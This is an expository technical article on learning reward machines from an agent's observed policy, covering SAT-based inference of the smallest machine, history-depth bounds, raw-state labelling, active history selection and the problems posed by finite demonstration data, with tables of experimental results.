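From the same cell of room B, the agent tends to head for a different room in each case, so the machine must have at least three nodes. The agent is never due to visit B while it stands in B, because arriving there moves the machine to its next node, but the node for B affects the agent's behaviour in the other rooms.

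Comparing behaviour within one cell avoids the problem that state merging has with the aimless robot. The robot's next room depends on where it is, but its action probabilities in any given cell are the same after every history, so a machine with one node is enough to describe it.

### Finding the smallest machine

Shehab and colleagues call a pair of histories that must lead to different nodes a *negative example*. They then use a SAT solver to find a machine that respects all of these pairs. For every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ and every event $k$, a yes-or-no variable $b_{ikj}$ states whether event $k$ moves the machine from $i$ to $j$. The solver has to satisfy these conditions:

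- From each node, each event leads to exactly one node.
- The two histories in a negative example end at different nodes.
- If an event leads to a node, repeating that event leaves the machine there.

The last condition is optional and suits tasks in which the length of each stage doesn't matter, so that "A, A, A, B" means the same as "A, B".

To express the condition on histories, let $B_k$ be a matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $b_{ikj}$ is true and 0 otherwise, and let $e_1$ be a column with a 1 for the initial node and 0 for the others. The node after events $k_1, \dots, k_l$ is then the position of the 1 in $B_{k_l}^\top \cdots B_{k_1}^\top e_1$. For a negative example, the columns for the two histories must have their 1s in different positions.

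The search begins with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution, so it returns the smallest machine that fits. A machine with four nodes and four events has $4^{16}$ possible transition tables, about 4.3 billion. For the patrol task, knowing the policy for histories of up to six events ruled out all but six tables. These tables describe the same machine with different names for the three non-initial nodes.

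The solver finds the machine's nodes and transitions but not its rewards. To find the rewards, Shehab and colleagues apply inverse reinforcement learning to the product of the machine and the environment, requiring the reward to depend only on the node and the next event.

The transition model matters mainly in this last step. The rule for separating histories applies to any agent whose choices depend only on its cell and node, even if the agent is wrong about how often it slips. An observer with the wrong transition model could therefore identify the four stages of the patrol correctly but assign them the wrong rewards.

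### How much history is enough

An agent might behave in the same way for a long time and then reveal a stage of the task that the observer had missed. Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer can stop at a finite depth. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the machine at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, it is enough to know the policy for histories of length

$$l = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

To see why, suppose the true machine and a learned one run side by side in the environment. Each situation consists of the environment's state and one node from each machine, so there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ different situations. A longer history must repeat a situation, and cutting out the steps between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation. Repeating this reduces any history to at most $l$ steps, so if a long history could show that the learned machine is wrong, a short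 one could too.

For the patrol task, the guarantee requires $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps. Nobody could record the policy after every history of that length, but six steps were enough in practice. An observer can stop early if every machine that still fits the observations leads to the same behaviour.

The observer then knows the machine up to *policy equivalence*. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if an agent that optimises its reward plus entropy behaves identically under both after every history that can occur there. Such machines may differ in their node names, their rewards, and any nodes that no possible history reaches. One may also have several nodes where the other has a single node that leads to the same behaviour.

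Shehab and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In the second, hallways separate the rooms. The last two involve moving three coloured blocks between three piles, and the blocks can be arranged in 60 ways.

| Task | Longest history | Negative examples | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, with the rule on repeated events | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s | True machine |
| Patrol, without that rule | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s | True machine |
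| Patrol with hallways | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s | True machine |
| Stack blocks in arrangements *a*, *b*, *c* in order | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s | True machine |
| Reach *a* and then *b* while avoiding *d* | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s | Over 1,000 machines with four nodes, or one with three |

Hallways between rooms make the required histories longer. The shortest history that leads to the last stage becomes "A, hallway, B, hallway, C" instead of "A, B, C", so the required depth depends on the layout of the environment as well as the task.

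The last task shows that policy equivalence can hide differences in reward. An agent that reaches *b* properly gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through *d*, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, nothing it does afterwards affects its reward, so it moves at random. An observer who compares behaviour after "*a*, *b*" and after "*a*, *d*, *b*" sees no difference, even though the first agent has succeeded and the second has permanently failed.

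The smallest machine merges these two outcomes into one node but can still explain why the agent avoided *d* earlier. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onwards is worth 10 in total, so a single reward of 10 on arrival has the same effect on the agent's earlier choices. The machine predicts the agent's behaviour correctly, but someone reading it as a description of the task can't tell from the node alone whether the agent succeeded.

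### Raw states and chosen histories

So far, the method has required the observer to be told which cells belong to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The observer sees only the sequence of cells, and the solver has to assign labels to the cells while it searches for the reward machine.

The negative examples are now pairs of cell sequences, and extra yes-or-no variables encode each cell's label. The sufficient depth is still $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$. In the patrol task, once the first cell's label is fixed, there are $4^{15}$ (about a billion) ways to give the other 15 cells one of four labels, and each can be combined with any of the 4.3 billion transition tables. Given the policy for histories of up to nine steps, the solver found 36 solutions. All of them have the correct rooms and machine, and they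 differ only in how the nodes and labels are named, with six ways to name each. The method also recovered irregular rooms shaped like Tetris pieces.

In a second task, the agent had to carry goods back and forth between two corners of a warehouse and avoid a danger zone. The method found the two corners and the danger zone and gave all other cells a single label.

Histories of cells multiply much faster than histories of events. At nine steps, the patrol task has 382,000 histories and about 414 million negative examples, which take up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with short histories and choose which longer ones to examine. Their algorithm samples the machines that still fit and searches for a pair of histories that some of them send to the same node and others send to different nodes, ideally with an even split. The observer then learns how the agent would behave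 after each history. If the behaviour differs, the machines that send both histories to the same node are wrong. If it doesn't, the observer can't rule out any machines, because an agent can behave the same way at two different nodes.

In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained after six steps, and five perfect halvings would have reduced them to the correct 36. The algorithm examined up to 250 pairs of histories at each further step. With a sample of 200 machines, only the correct solutions remained by step 13 in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 25 of 30 for a sample of 100. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 solutions.

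| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

In the warehouse, more than 150,000 solutions remained after three steps, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With a sample of 100 machines, the algorithm reached the correct solutions by step 12 in all 15 trials. Random choice had made no useful progress by step 20.

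These savings depend on the observer being able to choose a history and learn how the agent would act after it. This is easy with a simulated agent. With a person, the observer would have to bring about that exact sequence of states many times to estimate the action probabilities, often in an environment where moves don't always have the intended result.

Shehab and colleagues also point out that an agent may need memory either to keep track of its progress through a task or to make up for what it can't see. Their method is meant for the first case. Suppose a robot only wants to leave a building and has found that a door in room A is locked. It will take a different route from a robot that hasn't been to room A, so the two will act differently in the same cell. The method would then add a node to the reward machine, even though the robots have the same goal and differ only in what they know.

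### From exact policies to finite demonstrations

The rule for separating histories compares exact probabilities, but a finite record gives only estimates. Suppose the agent is in the same cell and at the same node after two different histories, and goes left half the time. If the observer records 100 choices after each history, the two counts of left moves will be equal only 5.6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, an observer who treated the recorded frequencies as exact probabilities would wrongly conclude that the histories lead to different nodes.

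The observer could ignore small differences, as ALERGIA does. With 100 choices after each history, a cutoff of two standard errors is 14 percentage points. About one in 20 pairs of histories that share a node would still look different. Each apparent difference becomes a strict condition for the SAT solver, and a single false one is enough to exclude the true machine. To expect no more than one such error in 1,000 pairs, the observer would have to ignore differences of up to 23 points, and would then miss many real ones.

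Real differences between nodes can be very small, because distant rewards have little influence on a choice. Suppose one move leaves the agent 20 steps from its next reward of 1 and another leaves it 22 steps away. With the discount factor from the experiments, the values differ by only $0.9^{20} - 0.9^{22} = 0.023$, so the agent picks the first move 50.6% of the time. At a node where the second move is better by the same margin, the agent picks the first move 49.4% of the time. It would take about 15,000 choices after each history to separate these two frequencies by two standard errors.

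The number of histories also increases the number of demonstrations needed. In the patrol task with unknown labels, the policy up to six steps already has 6,895 branches. Even if all were equally common, seeing each one 100 times would take several hundred thousand demonstrations. When an agent follows its task closely, some histories are much rarer than others, and the rare ones, such as arriving at B from the wrong direction, are often the most informative.

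The journal version of Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's work, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results from a known policy to demonstrations and adds tests on a robot arm with continuous movement and on data from experiments with mice. For the harder problem in which the labels are also unknown, the 2026 paper suggests estimating the policy in the same way but leaves robustness to finite data as an open question.
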